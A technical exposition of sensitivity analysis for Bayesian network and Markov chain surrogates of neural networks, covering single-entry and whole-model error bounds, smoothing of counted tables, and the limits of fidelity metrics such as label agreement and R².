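### Slopes and sharp bends

An entry's sensitivity value is the absolute slope of the sensitivity function at the entry's current value. In the fire-alarm case it is 18.6, so lowering t by 0.001 raises the answer by about 0.02. In the running example, P(C=1) = 0.35t + 0.17, where t is the entry P(B=1 | A=1), so the derivative of 0.35 found earlier is the same for every value of t.

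The second function is a straight line because the question involves no evidence, so there is nothing to divide by. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012) point out in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* that the slope of such a line never exceeds 1, since the answer must stay between 0 and 1 while t runs from 0 to 1. When the analyst sets a feature and conditions on nothing else, an error of 0.05 in one entry can therefore move each probability by at most 0.05, and a perturbation response by at most twice that. Henrion and colleagues warn that prediction may be more sensitive than diagnosis, and predictions do lack the protection that answers close to 0 or 1 have, but these limits still hold when there is no evidence.

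With evidence, the sensitivity function is usually a curve, which can be almost flat in one place and steep in another. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, contains a small invented model of cancer patients that shows the danger. The question is how probable a brain tumour is in a patient who has raised serum calcium but is not in a coma. The entry t is the probability of a coma in a patient with raised calcium and no tumour, which the model puts at 0.8. Working the answer out from the model's tables gives:

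| t | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a tumour | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The slope at 0.8 is only 0.55. Extending it in a straight line gives 0.23 at t = 0.99, less than a third of the true figure. The curve turns upwards because, as t approaches 1, almost every patient without a tumour would be in a coma, so a patient who is awake probably has a tumour. In *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012), Renooij and van der Gaag recommend checking how close an entry is to the curve's vertex, the point where the slope equals 1. Here the vertex is at about 0.86, close to the current value. An analyst who ranked entries by sensitivity value alone could rank this one low.

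Sometimes only the most likely value matters, as when a classifier chooses a label. For these cases, Renooij and van der Gaag use the admissible deviation, which is how far an entry can move before another value becomes the most likely. In the running example, C = 0 is slightly more likely than C = 1. Raising the entry from 0.9 to 0.943 makes C = 1 the more likely value, even though the entry's sensitivity value is modest.

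### Two bounds for a single entry

Chan and Darwiche prove two limits that hold for any Bayesian network, whatever its arrows and other entries. If t is an entry for a binary variable and q is the answer, then

|slope| ≤ q(1 − q) / [t(1 − t)].

And if t changes to t′ and the answer to q′,

|ln odds(q′) − ln odds(q)| ≤ |ln odds(t′) − ln odds(t)|.

The log-odds of the answer never change by more than the log-odds of the entry. Renooij and van der Gaag show that the slope limit also holds for variables with more than two values, provided the rest of the row keeps its proportions.

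The odds of the answer are P(y and e) divided by P(not y and e). Each of these probabilities has the form at + b(1 − t) for some nonnegative a and b. If t rises to t′, the first part grows by a factor of t′/t and the second shrinks by a factor of (1 − t′)/(1 − t). Each probability is the sum of the two parts, so it changes by a factor between these two. The odds of the answer change most when one probability changes by the first factor and the other by the second. They can therefore change by at most the ratio of the two factors, which is the factor by which the odds of t change. The limit on the slope is the same result for very small changes in t.

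In the fire-alarm case, lowering t from 0.01 to 0.003 divides the odds of t by 3.36. The answer starts at 0.25, which is odds of one third, so its new odds must lie between 0.099 and 1.12, and the new answer between 0.09 and 0.53. The actual new answer is about 0.50, near the top of that range. The slope, 18.6, is also close to its limit of 18.8. Changing t is almost a worst case because t multiplies the probability of every scenario without a fire and of none with one.

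Other entries in the same model hardly matter. Chan and Darwiche's software lists five single changes that would each raise the answer to 0.50. One raises the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03. Another raises the probability that people leave without an alarm from 0.001 to 0.923, a far larger change than any plausible error. The bounds use only t and q, so they don't show whether an entry is influential or hardly matters. In the running example they allow a slope of 0.485 × 0.515 / (0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.78, which is eight times the true slope of 0.35. If the function is known to be a straight line, the limit falls to 0.57.

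Still, the formulas explain the experiments. When an answer is near 0 or 1, q(1 − q) is small, which makes a well-supported diagnosis less sensitive to errors. When an entry is near 0 or 1, t(1 − t) is small, so a slight absolute error can have a large effect, as it did in Pathfinder. An answer can move most when it is near 0.5 and the entry is near 0 or 1.

Chan and Darwiche also use the bound in reverse to find how far an entry can move while keeping the answer within 0.05 of its current value. The ranges below follow from their formula. The image counts are roughly how many images a row would need for a 95% confidence interval around the entry to fit inside the range.

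| Entry | Safe range if the answer is 0.9 | Images needed | Safe range if the answer is 0.6 | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39–0.61 | 70 | 0.45–0.55 | 370 |
| 0.1 | 0.065–0.150 | 200 | 0.083–0.120 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0063–0.0158 | 1,800 | 0.0082–0.0122 | 9,300 |

The larger Liverpool tables, with about 20 images per row, can't guarantee an answer to within 0.05 in any of these cases. Many answers will be more accurate than the guarantee, but the analyst has to calculate the sensitivity functions to find out which ones.

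### Entries of zero

The log-odds of 0 are infinite, so the bound does not limit the error when an entry is wrongly 0. Chan and Darwiche give an example with two independent yes/no variables, X and Y, and evidence that they have the same value. If X has a one-in-a-million chance of being "yes" and Y has the same chance of being "no", then given the evidence, Y is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Changing X's chance of being "yes" to zero lowers the probability that Y is "yes" from 0.5 to 0.

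As with TaxiNet, counting can produce false zeros. A row estimated from 20 images will miss an outcome with a 5% probability about 36% of the time. Onisko and Druzdzel measured the effect of false zeros by rounding every probability in Hepar II to the nearest tenth or so, which turned 19% of them into zeros. Accuracy was 59.5% with probabilities rounded to hundredths, but only 29.5% with this coarser rounding. Replacing the new zeros with a small positive number raised it to 58.2%. Even a version in which every probability was close to 0 or 1 reached 47.9%.

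The size of the replacement made little difference, at least between 0.0001 and 0.01, so the repair is easy. But it would remove the zeros that Berthier and colleagues' outlier monitor relies on, and somebody would then have to choose a threshold.

### Using the probability of the evidence

The general bounds are often loose because they allow for the worst possible Bayesian network. Renooij and van der Gaag tighten them by using how the probability of the evidence depends on t. That probability is the denominator of the sensitivity function, c₃t + c₄. Let s = −c₄/c₃, the value of t at which the denominator would reach zero, which always lies outside the range from 0 to 1. If s is just outside that range, the evidence becomes very improbable at the nearer end, and the curve can bend sharply there. The curve is nearly straight when s is far away, because the evidence is then about equally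 probable whatever t is.

In the fire-alarm case s is −0.003, which explains the steep slope at t = 0.01. In the brain-tumour case it is 1.03, just beyond the end where the curve turns upwards. Renooij and van der Gaag work through a milder example with t = 0.1, an answer of 0.6 and s = −2, so the evidence becomes 1.5 times as probable as t goes from 0 to 1. The general bound on the slope is 2.67, and the new one is 0.95. The same information shows that the answer would stay between about 0.53 and 0.70 even if t fell to 0.

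One calculation finds s for every entry, and the results apply to any question with the same evidence. For a surrogate with nine features, the exact sensitivity functions for a given question are easy to compute, so the saving is small. The saving matters more when the analyst wants to cover all the evidence that might arise, possibly millions of combinations.

### Several entries at once

Entries counted from data are usually all slightly wrong at once. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, show that the combined effect depends on whether the entries share a table. A scenario uses only one row of each table, so it never multiplies two entries from the same table, and their effects on P(y and e) and on P(e) add up. Entries from different tables can occur in the same scenario, which adds product terms to the combined effect.

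In the running example, lowering P(B=1 | A=1) from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the response of C to A by 0.07, as before, and lowering P(C=1 | B=1) from 0.8 to 0.7 does the same. Making both changes reduces the response to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a fall of 0.13 rather than the 0.14 given by adding the two separate effects. The interaction is small here because both errors are small.

Testing entries one at a time can also miss an influence altogether. When there is smoke and people are leaving the building, the fire-alarm model gives a 2.87% probability that somebody has tampered with the alarm. The alarm's own table looks irrelevant because no change to a single entry in it can lower this probability to 1%, but changing several entries together can.

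Analysts rarely vary more than two entries at once systematically, because the computation grows quickly and the results become hard to interpret. Van der Gaag and colleagues also consider uncertainty analysis, which repeatedly draws all the entries at random from plausible ranges and records the spread of answers. Henrion and colleagues' noise experiment was of this kind. For a surrogate, the image counts could supply the ranges. The spread shows how uncertain an answer is, but not which entries are responsible.

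The argument for the single-entry bound doesn't apply to a Markov chain, because the chain uses the same entry at every step and a scenario can therefore contain t many times. Treating each use as a separate entry gives a weaker bound. Over 30 steps, the log-odds of the answer can move up to 30 times as far as those of the entry. The next section covers how errors accumulate across a whole surrogate and over many steps, using measures such as the Chan–Darwiche and total variation distances.

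### Altered tables and the network itself

All these results compare a Bayesian network with an altered copy of itself. Henrion and colleagues drew their patients from the unaltered model, so its probability tables were correct by construction. The bounds likewise limit how far the surrogate's answer can move when one of its own table entries changes. They apply to the neural network only if the surrogate, with the same arrows, could match the neural network's behavior under some set of entries. The analyst must also know how far the fitted entries could be from that set.

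TaxiNet's tables nearly meet this condition. Their entries directly describe the network's estimates, so correcting a wrong entry corrects the model, as long as errors on successive images are independent.

The condition can fail even when every entry is correct. In the network described earlier where B does not respond to A, the 0.9 and 0.2 in B's table are accurate proportions, yet the surrogate predicts that B responds to A. To remove this predicted response without changing how often B = 1, the analyst would have to replace both entries with 0.55, which would make the surrogate wrong about which images have B = 1.

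An analyst who knew only the sampling error would never consider so large a change. With 10,000 images in each row, the 95% interval around 0.9 would run from about 0.894 to 0.906, and the single-entry bound would correctly show that the surrogate's answers were stable over that range. Missing arrows can cause the same kind of failure. Only one test by Pradhan and colleagues went beyond altered tables. It used patients with diseases outside the model, and performance fell only modestly. But it scored diagnoses of patients on whom no one had intervened, so it gives little reason to expect an incomplete surrogate to predict the effects of an intervention.

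## How errors across the whole surrogate add up

The single-entry bounds apply when only one entry is wrong. A surrogate fitted by counting has errors in every table, and their combined effect is what matters.

### The size of the errors

The larger Liverpool tables, with three parents and ten intervals per feature, have 1,000 rows and average 20 images per row. Suppose the true probability of some interval is 0.1. The standard error of an estimate from 20 images is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or about 0.07, so estimates of 0.05 and 0.15 will be common. About 12% of such estimates will be zero. A surrogate with three features in each of three layers has six such tables, with 60,000 entries in total.

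Images are also spread unevenly across the rows, so some rows will have only a few and others none. As the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, counting gives no estimate for an empty row, even though its combination of parent values may have a positive probability.

Errors in different rows partly cancel when an answer averages over many of them. If the images were spread evenly across the rows, setting one parent to a given interval would leave 100 rows with 2,000 images between them, and the standard error would drop from 0.067 to about 0.007. An analyst who sets all three parents at once relies on a single row, so there are no errors from other rows to cancel its own.

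One way to combine the errors is to carry the uncertainty in each row through to the answer. *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (2013) does this by giving each row a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1, and deriving an interval for the answer. In the running example, if each row for B and C is estimated from 20 images, a rougher calculation of the same kind gives the response of C to A, 0.49, a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.71. Such an interval assumes that the errors in different rows are independent and that the surrogate's arrows are correct. A guarantee that holds for any combination of errors needs a measure of distance between whole distributions.

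### The Chan–Darwiche distance

Chan and Darwiche proposed a suitable measure in *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change* (2005). For every complete scenario, divide its probability under one distribution by its probability under the other. If M is the largest of these ratios and m the smallest, the distance is

D = ln M − ln m.

In the running example, suppose the entry P(B=1 | A=1) is 0.9 in one version of the surrogate and 0.8 in another. The ratio is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for scenarios with A = 1 and B = 1, 0.2/0.1 = 2 for those with A = 1 and B = 0, and 1 for those with A = 0. The distance is ln 2 − ln 0.89 = 0.81.

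The distance limits how far any answer can move, with or without evidence. The odds of y given evidence e are P(y and e) divided by P(not y and e), and both probabilities are sums over scenarios. If every scenario's probability changes by a factor between m and M, each sum also changes by a factor between m and M. The odds therefore change by a factor between m/M and M/m, which means that

|ln odds(new) − ln odds(old)| ≤ D.

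No smaller limit would work for every question, because if the evidence leaves only the scenarios with ratios M and m, the odds between them change by a factor of exactly M/m. With a distance of 0.81, an answer of 0.6 can move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.77.

When all the errors are in one table, Chan and Darwiche calculate the distance from that table alone. For a two-valued variable, they use the largest change in log-odds in any row. This can be too low, because the largest and smallest ratios, M and m, may come from different rows. Renooij (2012), in *Generalised Co-variation for Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, compares M and m across the whole table and proves that an earlier approximation is only a lower bound. Suppose that in the running example 0.9 falls to 0.8 and 0.2 falls to 0.1. Each row's log-odds change by 0.81, but the ratios run from 0.5 to 2, so the distance is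 ln 4 = 1.39. Among images where A and B differ, the share with A = 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. This multiplies the odds by four, which is more than a distance of 0.81 would allow.

Several small errors in one table can change a result as much as one large error. In the fire-alarm model, Chan and Darwiche looked for ways to lower the probability of tampering, given smoke and people leaving, from 2.87% to 2.5%. Changing a single entry of the alarm's table requires moving it from 0.85 to 0.677, a log-odds change of 0.995. If all four rows change together, each needs a log-odds change of only 0.445.

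The single-entry bound also assumes that the other entries in the row keep their proportions to one another, but sampling errors rarely preserve those proportions. In one of Renooij's examples, the first entry in a row of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 rises to 0.8. The distance is 2.48 if the other two entries keep their proportions, but 3.11 if they split the remaining 0.2 equally.

When several tables contain errors, the total distance is at most the sum of the tables' separate distances. It equals that sum when the tables have no variables in common. If they share variables, the total can be smaller, because the most extreme ratios in each table may belong to scenarios that cannot occur together. For example, lowering P(B=1 | A=1) from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a distance of 0.81, and lowering P(C=1 | B=1) from 0.8 to 0.7 gives 0.54, but making both changes gives 0.94 rather than 1.35.

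Even so, the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful for a surrogate of realistic size. Suppose every entry in the six large Liverpool tables were between half and twice its true value. Each table could contribute a distance of ln 4, so the odds of an answer could change by a factor of up to 4⁶ = 4,096. If the surrogate's answer were 0.5, the guarantee would only place the true answer between 0.0002 and 0.9998. Real errors would almost never combine this badly, but the guarantee doesn't reflect that because the distance depends only on the most extreme ratios.

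### Why a good average fit gives no such bound

Kullback–Leibler divergence is a more familiar measure of the gap between two distributions. It averages the log ratio over scenarios, weighting each by its true probability:

KL(P, Q) = sum over scenarios of P × ln(P/Q).

Analysts often judge a surrogate Q by the average log-probability it gives to new images. Apart from sampling error, that score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the surrogate with the highest score also has the smallest divergence.

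A small divergence does protect answers that involve no evidence. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the probability of every event within about 0.07 of its true value. Conditional answers have no such protection. Suppose some piece of evidence occurs in one image in 10,000. Among those images, the true probability of y is 0.5 but the surrogate gives 0.01, and the surrogate is exactly right about everything else. The divergence is only

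0.0001 × [0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99)] = 0.00016.

If the evidence were ten times rarer, the divergence would be ten times smaller, but the answer would be just as wrong. An error this large is possible at any nonzero divergence, however small. The Chan–Darwiche distance is ln 99, or about 4.6, regardless of how rare the evidence is.

Choi, Chan and Darwiche (2012) raise this problem for removing arrows from a Bayesian network in *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion*. Earlier methods measured the simplified network's divergence from the original before any evidence arrived, whereas Choi and colleagues measure it after conditioning on the evidence at hand. This is sensible when the analyst knows which question will arise, but a general-purpose surrogate has to answer questions about many kinds of evidence.

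The weakness comes from weighting scenarios by their probability. *Sensitivity analysis in multilinear probabilistic models* (Leonelli, Görgen and Smith, 2017) places Kullback–Leibler divergence in a large family of measures that all do this, and notes that the Chan–Darwiche distance lies outside it. Giving rare scenarios little weight may be acceptable when studying a classifier's everyday behaviour, but safety questions are often about rare scenarios, so a good average fit is weaker evidence there.

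### False zeros and smoothing

If the surrogate gives zero probability to a scenario that can occur, m is 0 and ln m is minus infinity. A single entry wrongly set to zero therefore makes the Chan–Darwiche distance infinite, however accurate the other 59,999 entries are. If every entry in the large Liverpool tables had a true probability of 0.1 and every row had 20 images, about 7,300 entries would be wrongly set to zero.

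The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number m of imaginary images to every cell before dividing. (This m is not the smallest ratio.) *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) gives the formula as

estimate = (images in the cell + m) / (images in the row + number of values × m).

Common choices are m = 1 and m = 1/2, and m = 0 gives the plain count. *BayesInsights* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing to avoid zeros in its Bayesian networks of software delivery at Bloomberg, which were fitted to more than 2,000 survey responses.

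Smoothing moves every row towards the same uniform distribution, so the rows become more alike and the child appears to depend less on its parents. With ten intervals and m = 1, it adds ten imaginary images to a row of 20 real ones. The probability of an empty interval rises from 0 to 1/30, or 0.03, and that of an interval containing all 20 images falls from 1.0 to 0.70. If every row has 20 images, the difference between any two rows shrinks to two-thirds of its original size, and an effect that passes through two such tables shrinks to 4/9. The effect shrinks less in the running example because its variables have only two values. With 20 images per row and m = 1, the response of C to A falls from 0.49 to 0.40.

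A smaller m distorts the rows less but leaves larger errors at the false zeros. With m = 0.1, the two-table effect keeps about 91% of its size, but an interval with a true probability of 0.1 and no images gets an estimate of 0.005, 21 times too low. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025) warns that adding the same amount to every cell can make estimates brittle. An empty row becomes uniform whatever m is, so any response that depends on that row comes from the smoothing rather than the neural network.

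Smoothing does not always make the distance finite. If a combination of features is impossible in the neural network, a positive entry for it in the surrogate makes the ratio infinite in the opposite direction.

### Total variation distance and the diameter of a table

In *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024) argue that Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Chan–Darwiche distance are both too sensitive to errors in small probabilities, which often have little effect on a decision. They recommend total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If P(B=1) is 0.55 in one version of the surrogate and 0.50 in another, the distance between the two distributions of B is 0.05.

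Under total variation distance, a wrongly zero entry causes no special trouble, because changing 0.001 to 0 adds almost nothing to the distance. Conditional answers are still vulnerable, though less so than under Kullback–Leibler divergence. The error in a conditional answer is a weighted average of two errors in joint probabilities, divided by the probability of the evidence. Neither joint error can exceed the total variation distance, so the answer can move by at most that distance divided by the probability of the evidence. With a distance of 0.01, this bound is 0.02 for evidence that occurs half the time, but it allows any error for evidence that occurs 1% of the time.

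To track how errors spread through the surrogate, Leonelli and colleagues define the diameter of a probability table as the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. The diameter is 0 if the variable does not depend on its parents, and 1 if two of the rows have no possible value in common. In the running example, B's rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), so its table has a diameter of 0.7, as does C's. The TaxiNet table of estimated headings has a diameter of 0.85, which is the distance between its rows for left and right.

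The main theorem concerns an error in the distribution of the parents when the child's own table is correct:

error in child ≤ diameter × error in parents.

The proof matches up the parts of the two parent distributions that agree. Suppose the surrogate has P(A=1) = 0.5 but the true value is 0.6. We can pair the images so that 90% have the same value of A in both versions, and these produce no error in B. For the other 10%, A changes from 0 to 1, which raises the proportion with B = 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. The error in P(B=1) is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. In general, the mismatched images move from one row to another, and any two rows differ by no more than the diameter. The same step from B to C reduces the error to 0.07 × 0.7 = 0.049, which is 0.49 times the original error.

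Errors in the child's own table add to this by at most the largest total variation distance between any row and its correct version. If P(A=1) is off by 0.02 and every row for B and C is off by 0.05, the error in B is at most 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.064, and the error in C is at most 0.7 × 0.064 + 0.05 = 0.095.

Leonelli and colleagues apply the method to a small Bayesian network for diagnosing shortness of breath. Lung cancer depends only weakly on smoking, with a diameter of 0.09. The variable for whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer has a diameter of 1, because its parents determine it completely, and the chest X-ray result has a diameter of 0.93. An error in the part of the model that contains smoking, bronchitis and lung cancer is therefore multiplied by at most 0.93 × 1 × 0.09, or about 0.08, by the time it reaches the X-ray result. An error in the part that contains tuberculosis,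 lung cancer and the variable combining them can keep up to 93% of its size. Someone who cares about the X-ray result should therefore spend more effort on the second part.

Their other example has 15 variables and 38 arrows, which an algorithm learned from a survey of Italian firms. The table for whether a firm's revenue grew has a diameter of 0.167, the lowest in the model, so an error of 0.1 in the distribution of its parents would move the answer by less than 0.02. They also measure the strength of each arrow by its largest effect when the other parents stay fixed, and combine the strengths along every path to score each variable's influence on growth. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with a ranking by mutual information, which measures how much observing one variable reveals about another. Scores based only on the graph reached at most 0.66. This supports the diameter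 as an easily computed summary of the full model, but mutual information concerns observing a variable, so the comparison did not test the effect of setting one.

These results are harder to apply to the larger Liverpool surrogates. For a row with 20 images and ten equally likely intervals, the expected total variation error is about 0.26. The errors of three features in one layer could together reach 0.77, so the bound would exclude almost nothing. The diameters are also unreliable. Even if a feature did not depend on its parents, two rows of 20 images would differ by about 0.37 on average by chance, and the diameter is the largest difference among nearly 500,000 pairs of rows. An analyst would need fewer intervals, fewer parents or many more images to separate strong dependence from noise.

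### Shrinking errors and shrinking sensitivities

In the running example, 0.49 is both the factor by which an error in A shrinks and the surrogate's perturbation response of C to A. The two are equal because, in a chain of two-valued variables, a table's diameter is the difference that setting the parent makes to the child. A surrogate that shrinks errors strongly therefore also gives small responses, so an error too small to matter for a probability can still be large compared with the response.

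Suppose ten tables in a row each have a true diameter of 0.7, but sampling error makes each one 0.75 in the surrogate. The true response from one end to the other is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, while the surrogate's is 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056. The absolute error is less than 0.03, but the surrogate has doubled the response. If the analyst is comparing this route with another whose true response is 0.04, the ranking is wrong. The contraction theorem is therefore much more helpful for estimating the probability of a label than for ranking distant features by influence.

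### Errors over many steps

A Markov chain uses the same table at every step, so the two sources of error combine in the same way each time. Suppose each row of the table is within 0.02 of the truth in total variation distance and the diameter is 0.7. Then

error after the next step ≤ 0.7 × current error + 0.02.

Starting from the correct state, the error is at most 0.02 after one step, 0.034 after two and 0.065 after ten. It stays below 0.02 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.067, the size at which shrinking would remove as much error as each step adds. If errors didn't shrink, the bound would be 0.20 after ten steps, and after 50 it would no longer exclude any error. The 0.02 has to cover every way the real system departs from the chain, including any dependence on earlier states that the chain leaves out.

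This result applies to the chance of being in a particular state at a given time, but safety analysts usually want to know whether the system will ever enter an unsafe state. To find out, they make that state absorbing, meaning that the chain can't leave it. The probability that the next state is the unsafe one is then 1 in the unsafe state's row, but may be 0.001 in a safe state's row. These rows differ by 0.999, so the diameter is almost 1 and errors hardly shrink.

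In the simplest case, every safe state has the same risk of leading to the unsafe one at each step. The probability of failure within n steps is then 1 − (1 − risk)ⁿ.

| Steps | Failure probability at a risk of 0.001 per step | Failure probability at a risk of 0.002 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

An error of 0.001 in one entry grows to 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The gap closes again in very long runs, but only because failure becomes almost certain at either risk.

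To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure over 1,000 steps is below 5%, we must show that the risk per step is below about 0.00005, which takes around 58,000 observed steps without a failure. That is about 59 complete runs, and 59 runs without a failure would establish the 5% limit directly, without assuming that the steps within a run are independent. The chain therefore doesn't reduce the amount of data needed in this simple case. It can help when failure requires several intermediate events that are each common enough to measure, if the chain correctly describes how one leads to the next.

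Errors also accumulate when the answer is a total, such as the time a task takes. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that crosses a grid with five types of terrain to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse. At each move the vehicle may slip and stay where it is, with a probability that depends on the terrain. When these probabilities are estimated from between 12 and 60 samples per terrain, the Markov chain predicts an expected journey of 25.51 steps, compared with 21.62 under the true probabilities.

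The errors add up cell by cell, because a cell with slipping probability p takes 1/(1 − p) steps to cross on average. For the first terrain, 12 samples gave an estimate of p = 0.50, but the true value is 0.25, so the chain predicts an average of 2 steps per cell instead of 1.33. The published derivatives imply that the route crosses four such cells, which add about 2.7 of the 3.9 extra steps. The other terrains add the remaining 1.2.

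A parameter's sensitivity doesn't account for how well that parameter has already been estimated. The expected journey time is most sensitive to the fourth terrain, with a derivative of 22.96 compared with 16.00 for the first, but the fourth terrain already had 60 samples and its estimate of 0.53 was close to the true 0.50. Badings and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with an interval that narrows as samples accumulate, and differentiate the upper limit on the journey time with respect to the number of samples. One more sample from the first terrain should lower that limit by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for the fourth. Their method handles chains with more than a million states and thousands of parameters, so a surrogate's size is rarely a reason to rank its entries by parameter sensitivity alone.

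## Whether matching predictions implies matching responses

Nobody can trace every error in a large surrogate table by table, so researchers usually test the finished model by comparing its predictions with the network's on new inputs. They report how often, or how closely, the two match. That score compares outputs without measuring how they change, which is what a sensitivity describes. Close predictions guarantee close responses only under some conditions, which are narrower than one would expect from a high score.

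### High scores for recurrent networks

Some of the highest scores come from automata, small state machines that imitate a recurrent network. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, recorded a network's hidden states and grouped them into clusters. They rewrote each training text as the sequence of clusters it passed through, followed by the network's label, and merged points in these sequences that had similar continuations. The resulting automaton is close to a Markov chain. To label a new text, they followed its clusters through the automaton and chose the most probable label from the state it reached. In one example with two clusters, a film review ends in a state that leads to "positive" with probability 0.85.

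Their fidelity measure is label agreement:

fidelity = (test inputs on which both models give the same label) / (all test inputs).

It averaged 94.29% over 20 networks, ranging from about 86% to 100%. An earlier method that kept only the most frequent move out of each cluster scored between 52% and 65%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built 40-state surrogates in a similar way for *DeepSeer*, a tool for finding faults in recurrent networks. On test data, the surrogates matched the network's label for 99.88% of online comments (toxic or not), 97.04% of Quora questions (sincere or not) and 85.59% of news articles (four topics). Wang and colleagues conclude that such surrogates "can faithfully represent the behavior of RNNs".

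These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the surrogates rely on the network. As Dong and colleagues point out, their automaton reads the sequence of hidden states that the network produced from the text, not the text itself. The network's label depends only on the last of those states. If an analyst changes a word, the network has to run again before the automaton can make a prediction, and by then the network's answer is available.

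Label agreement can also be high when one label is much more common than the others. In the comment data, 92% of the training examples are non-toxic, and the network labels 95% of the training examples correctly. A surrogate that predicted "non-toxic" every time would therefore agree with the network on at least 87% of the examples (0.92 + 0.95 − 1), and its response to every perturbation would be zero.

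The same imbalance affects a worked scenario in *DeepSeer*. A developer studies an insulting comment that the network wrongly classifies as positive, and notices that the running prediction switches from negative to positive at the word "quarters". Of the 28 training comments that contain the word, 27 are positive, so the developer concludes that the network has learned a false association. But about 26 of any 28 comments would be positive. The scenario also suggests that the effect of an insult on the prediction fades quickly, so another word in the same place might have had the same effect as "quarters". Deleting "quarters" and running the network again would help distinguish the two explanations.

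### What the common metrics can detect

Label agreement ignores confidence. A perturbation that lowers a label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 changes the network's output substantially but leaves the label the same. Other metrics compare the predicted probabilities, or directly compare how the surrogate and the network respond to perturbations.

| Metric | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
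|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Share of inputs on which the labels match | Any change in probability that leaves the label alone |
| R² | 1 − (mean squared gap between outputs) / (variance of the network's outputs) | Large errors on rare inputs, and wrong slopes |
| Squared probability disagreement | Mean of (surrogate's probability − network's probability)² | The same failures as R² |
| Squared correlation of responses (r²) | Square of the correlation between the two models' changes under the same perturbations | Responses that are all half the right size, or that all have the wrong sign |
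| Infidelity | Mean of (predicted change − actual change)² | Failures under perturbations outside the chosen set |

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can miss important parts of a network's behaviour despite a high R². Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. In predicting the actual costs, however, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. The network's advantage over a linear model was in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

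R² also depends on which inputs the analyst uses. When Eshbaugh repeated the exercise with Californian house prices, the surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 in areas with middling incomes but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. It was also about 0.65 in the richest tenth, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network there and clearly worse in the middle range. These results are evidence against treating a fit score as a general guarantee, but they do not measure whether the surrogate and the network respond alike to changes in the inputs, because the experiments compared predictions without perturbing the inputs.

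For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, recommends squared disagreement. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.7 and the surrogate gives it 0.6, the disagreement is 0.01. This equals the surrogate's extra expected loss under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, if the network's probabilities were true. Burger also defines a skill score,

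skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement) / (disagreement of a simple reference model).

If the skill score's reference always predicts the network's average probability, a surrogate that does the same scores zero, however common one label is. The score therefore corrects the problem with the toxic comments, but it still compares only outputs.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, compares changes in output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula as

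infidelity = average over perturbations I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Here s is the network's output, x is the original input, and φ lists the claimed sensitivity to each input feature. The product φ·I is the predicted change, and the square bracket contains the actual change. In the running example, the surrogate predicts a response of 0.49 and the hypothetical network's actual response is 0.25, so that perturbation contributes 0.24², or about 0.058. Of the metrics in the table, this one comes closest to measuring what a user of sensitivities needs to know, but it requires running the network on perturbed inputs.

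### Close values and different slopes

Let f(x) be the network's output as one feature x varies, and let g(x) be the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate adds a small, fast ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + e·sin(x/e²).

Suppose the surrogate's output equals the network's plus a small ripple, e·sin(x/e²), with e > 0. The two outputs never differ by more than e, but their slopes differ by (1/e)·cos(x/e²), which reaches 1/e. With e = 0.01, the outputs agree to within 0.01 everywhere, while the slopes can differ by 100. Making e smaller increases the largest difference in slope even as the outputs get closer, so close agreement in outputs does not by itself guarantee agreement in slopes.

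The error in a predicted effect is easier to bound when the perturbation has a definite size. If the surrogate's and the network's outputs differ by at most e at both x and x + h, the effects of the perturbation differ by at most 2e, as with approximate abstraction. The average slopes over the step therefore differ by at most 2e/h.

Suppose e is 0.02. If the surrogate's effect is 0.49, the network's is between 0.45 and 0.53, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If the surrogate's effect is 0.03, the network's is between −0.01 and 0.07, and even its direction is uncertain. Prediction agreement is therefore a more reliable guide to large effects than to small ones. It also limits the error in the average slope more tightly over large steps, since that error is at most 0.08 for a step of 0.5 but can be 4 for a step of 0.01.

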